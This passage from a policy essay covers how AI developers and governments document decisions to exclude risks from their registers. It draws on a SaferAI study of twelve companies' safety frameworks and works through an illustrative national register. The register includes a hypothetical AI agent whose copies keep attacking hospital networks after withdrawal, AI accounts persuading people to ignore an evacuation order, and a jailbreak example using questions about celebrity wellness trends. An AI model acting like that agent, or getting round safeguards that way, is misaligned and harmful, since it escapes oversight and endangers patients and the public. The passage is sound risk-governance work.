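Naming the failed test also makes it clear when to revisit the decision. If a risk was excluded because nobody could measure it, and researchers then develop a good measure, the reason no longer applies and the assessors have to reconsider the risk. An exclusion without a recorded reason can stay in force indefinitely, because there is no stated reason for new findings to disprove.

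The record should give the estimate and the threshold as well as the name of the failed test. "Failed severity" might mean that the team estimated 40 deaths against a threshold of 50, or two deaths against a threshold of 5,000. A small correction to the estimate could change the first decision.

### How twelve developers explain their exclusions

Stelling and colleagues did their research at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. In their study, first published in December 2025, they scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, another gave the rest, and two more checked all of them for consistency. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

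One criterion is whether a developer justifies and documents its decisions to leave out risks. A developer can meet it by including all the main risks, which for chatbots are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including through automated AI research. It must also break loss of control down into parts. Otherwise, it has to give strong reasons for each omission, based on published research, its own threat modelling if it is open about that modelling, or a review by named outside experts. A developer gets further credit for naming risks it might monitor later and saying precisely what would make it start monitoring them.

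| Score for justifying exclusions | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI and Meta both publish inclusion tests, but neither explains which tests the excluded risks fail. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it, and researchers replied that this was a reason to study the threat more closely. Anthropic said it treated cyber operations less strictly than weapons because similar abilities might help defenders, which might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. This is a better reason because outsiders can at least look for evidence on it.

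Cohere justified its exclusions by saying that the research is immature, but it scored only 10%. The researchers object that Cohere does not say how it reached the decision or what would change it. I think that is fair, because research on any new risk is immature at first, and Cohere does not indicate how mature it would have to become.

Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand. The study describes it as the only developer to cover all four main risks, and praises it for breaking down loss of control, which seems to meet the criterion in the first way. The researchers gave its coverage 75%, so perhaps they thought the breakdown was incomplete, but another scorer could easily have given a higher score.

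Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual scores. They checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Without G42, only two of eleven developers scored above 10%.

The criterion also counts for only 5% of the overall score, so the overall ranking gives companies little incentive to explain their omissions.

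Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the study scored them, and OpenAI has announced a revision. Comparing the companies today would require scoring their frameworks again.

### What silence might mean

A company that publishes no reasons may still have good ones. NVIDIA's framework describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards", which could contain careful notes on every rejected risk. Companies also have grounds for keeping such notes private. *Blueprints of Trust*, a proposal from staff at the software company Red Hat (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that too much detail about hazards could show attackers what to exploit, and that people might treat a documented risk as proof of negligence.

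Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing the hazards in general terms, along with the design and evaluation methods, and giving the exact prompts, filter settings and ways around the safeguards only to trusted people. They compare this with open-source software. Critics once argued that publishing code would help attackers, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues say it helped outsiders find flaws and sped up fixes.

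The comparison is imperfect because a company can repair a software flaw and send out the repair, but nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen. However, a screening record does not need to include such instructions, and an entry such as "Manipulation: failed severity, March 2026" would not help an attacker. Developers already publish far more about the risks on their lists. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI has published a threat model for biological and chemical weapons that identifies four points in an attack where the company can intervene, and names the outside bodies that helped. A line about an excluded risk seems unlikely to be more dangerous than that.

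Some reasons have to stay secret. A government might leave out an attack because it has a defence that the attackers do not know about. It could still publish the candidate, the date and the name of an independent reviewer who has read the full reason. A company worried about lawsuits could give its complete record to a regulator and publish a shorter one.

A company may have done work that it hasn't published, but outsiders can rely only on its word for that. They need a published record most when the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

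### Four candidates in one register

Suppose a country of 20 million people keeps a register of acute risks, which it defines as emergencies that could begin within five years and would need a response within days. The country, the thresholds and all the judgements here are illustrative, and another team could reasonably decide differently. The team applies four tests:

1. Event: would the risk take the form of a discrete emergency of this kind?
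2. Severity: could a plausible version kill 50 people, cost £500 million, or cut off an essential service to 100,000 people for three days?
3. Pathway: can the team write down every step from the AI system to the harm, with no step that the evidence rules out?
4. Difference: would it need a different owner, different controls or a different response plan from every existing entry?

The team leaves out a candidate that fails the event, severity or pathway test. If the evidence cannot settle one of those tests, the team puts the candidate on the watch list. If a candidate passes all three but fails the difference test, the team adds it to an existing entry. A candidate that passes all four tests gets its own entry.

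| | Attack on a water utility | Loss of control of an agent | Large-scale manipulation | Gradual job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Untrained criminals use a general-purpose model to stop a company's pumps, and 300,000 people lose their water for four days | An agent used by thousands of organisations breaks into hospital networks, and copies carry on after its developer withdraws it | During a flood, a hostile group's AI accounts talk privately to a million people and persuade some to ignore an evacuation order | Over ten years, employers replace 300,000 clerical workers with AI |
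| Scope and assumptions | One company at a time; neighbours can lend water tankers | Nobody is directing the agent; some copies run on rented computers abroad | Emergencies only, because election interference has its own entry | Steady losses, with no sudden wave of redundancies |
| Grouped with | Cyberattacks on water | Nothing, but linked to cyberattacks | Nothing, but linked to floods | Nothing |
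| Event | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Severity | Pass | Pass | Unsettled | Pass |
| Pathway | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Difference | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence and its kind | Attacks on water companies (incidents); a model's success on a simulated network (capability test) | Break-ins by agents in 2026 (precursors); a written pathway (argument) | A calculation with a guessed effect (argument) | Economists' forecasts (expert judgement) |
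| Dissent | One member expects several attacks at once | One member prefers the watch list | Two members would list it now | One member expects sudden losses and unrest |
| Decision | Merge | Own entry | Watch list | Leave out, and refer to the list of chronic risks |
| Responsible, and date | Environment ministry, 1 December 2026 | Technology ministry, 1 December 2026 | Interior ministry, 1 December 2026 | Labour ministry, 1 December 2026 |
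| Reopen if | Attackers stop three water companies' pumps in one week | Developers stop every copy within an hour in two national drills | AI accounts hold private conversations with 100,000 people during an emergency | Employers report 50,000 redundancies due to AI in one month |

The attack on the water company needs the same response with or without AI, so the team merges it into the entry for cyberattacks on water, provided the entry's owner mentions AI and reconsiders the likelihood. The team bases its trigger for reopening the decision on a weakness in the existing plan, which is designed for one attack and relies on tankers borrowed from neighbouring companies. If attackers stopped three companies' pumps in the same week, the neighbours would have no tankers to lend and the plan would fail.

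Loss of control gets its own entry even though the team knows of no case in which copies of an AI system kept attacking after the developer withdrew it. The dissenter wants to wait for such a case before adding the entry. The majority reply that the country might not cope well with the first one. They also record what would count against the entry. If developers could reliably stop every copy, including those on rented computers, the existing plan for cyberattacks might be enough.

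For manipulation, the severity test depends on what share of people the accounts would persuade to stay, which nobody knows. If the accounts reach a million people and persuade 1% of them, 10,000 more people remain in the flood's path. If one in 200 of those people dies, there are 50 deaths, which is the threshold. At 0.1%, there would be five. The two dissenters think 1% is likely enough to justify an entry now. The others are willing to wait because a first case would probably be limited, and officials could change how they issue warnings before the next flood.

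Job displacement could easily be the most expensive of the four risks. If each of the 300,000 workers lost £5,000 a year, the cost would be £1.5 billion a year. It fails the screening because it would not require an emergency response on any particular day. If the country had been compiling a register of chronic risks, job displacement would have qualified and the water attack would not. The labour ministry has to confirm that it has accepted the referral. Otherwise, the owner of each list might assume that the other list covers the risk.

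### Writing a trigger that someone can observe

Unlike an excluded risk, a risk on a watch list has somebody assigned to look for the evidence. Redundancies are excluded from the acute register, so nobody at the labour ministry has to count them for it, although anyone can bring the figure to the team. Because manipulation is on the watch list, the interior ministry must name an official, specify which reports that person will read, and set a date for the next check.

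The team's first draft of a trigger for manipulation might be "Reconsider if AI becomes much more persuasive". Two people could read the same news and disagree about whether this had happened. A second draft could use the calculation above: "Reconsider if AI conversations make at least 1% more people ignore a safety instruction." This is precise and comes from the severity threshold, but hardly anyone could observe it. If 10% of people would ignore the instruction anyway, a trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. The trigger might never be met because nobody ran so large a trial.

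The third draft uses the number of people contacted instead: "Reconsider within 30 days if a social media platform or public body, here or abroad, reports that AI accounts held private conversations with at least 100,000 people during an emergency." Platforms can count accounts and messages, so an official can check this by reading their reports. A real drawback is that it measures the attempt rather than its success. But it only requires the team to review the decision, so a false alarm would mean little more than an extra meeting.

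The 100,000 figure is a tenth of the number in the scenario. A trigger set at a million would be met only when the emergency was already happening, and countries that need longer to prepare need an earlier trigger. Stelling and colleagues criticise Meta on similar grounds. Meta's process for adding newly discovered risks starts when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss harmful abilities below that level.

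Even a good trigger can fail without anyone noticing, because a platform may stop publishing its reports or the official may change jobs. Every item therefore also needs a review date. The reviewer should first check whether anyone has been watching for the trigger, since a year without an alarm means little if nobody read the reports.

How often a risk is reviewed should depend on how quickly the evidence about it changes. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks on testing frequency for promising to repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and after a set increase in computing power. The team could similarly review manipulation every six months and whenever a much more capable model comes out. A yearly review is probably enough for job displacement.

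### Separating new evidence from a relaxed standard

When a risk is removed from a register, either the evidence has changed or the assessors have changed how much evidence they require. Without a log of the changes, readers can't tell which happened. Stelling and colleagues found this problem in several revisions. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might show some testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version mentions only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

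xAI also dropped numerical capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final version without them came out in August. The order of events does not establish why xAI removed the thresholds. The company may have concluded that they were badly chosen, but it left outsiders to guess.

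Anthropic handled a larger change better. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published long explanations, so readers who disagree with the decision know which arguments to dispute. The British government gave a much shorter reason for removing Russian gas disruption from its risk register, which was that the country relies less on Russian gas, but that reason is also specific enough to dispute.

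Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a format that registers could borrow. Each hazard in an AI system gets a permanent number, such as ASH-2025-0142, and each new version of the system's documentation lists the hazards affected, the changes and the date. In their invented example, users get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot by asking about celebrities' wellness trends. The developer numbers the hazard, strengthens a filter, rewrites the chatbot's instructions and records all this under version 1.3. A permanent number would let readers follow a candidate risk even after assessors renamed or merged it. But the format records changes to the system, and a screening log must also record changes to the tests.

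Assessors can then separate the effects of new evidence and new tests by applying both the old and new tests to both the old and new evidence. Suppose the team wants to remove its entry for loss of control in 2028. One developer has since stopped all copies of its AI system in a drill, and the team has raised its severity thresholds tenfold, to a level the scenario does not reach.

| | Evidence from 2026 | Evidence from 2028 |
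|---|---|---|
| Tests from 2026 | Own entry | Own entry |
| Tests from 2028 | Leave out | Leave out |

The new tests are enough to remove the entry even without the drill, whereas the old tests would have kept it, because they required more than one successful drill by one developer. The log should therefore record that the team relaxed its standard, even if the announcement mentions the drill.

A higher threshold may be sensible if the register has become too long to use, but the team would have to apply it to floods, fires and every other entry. If loss of control is the only risk that the new threshold removes, the team should explain why it chose that figure.
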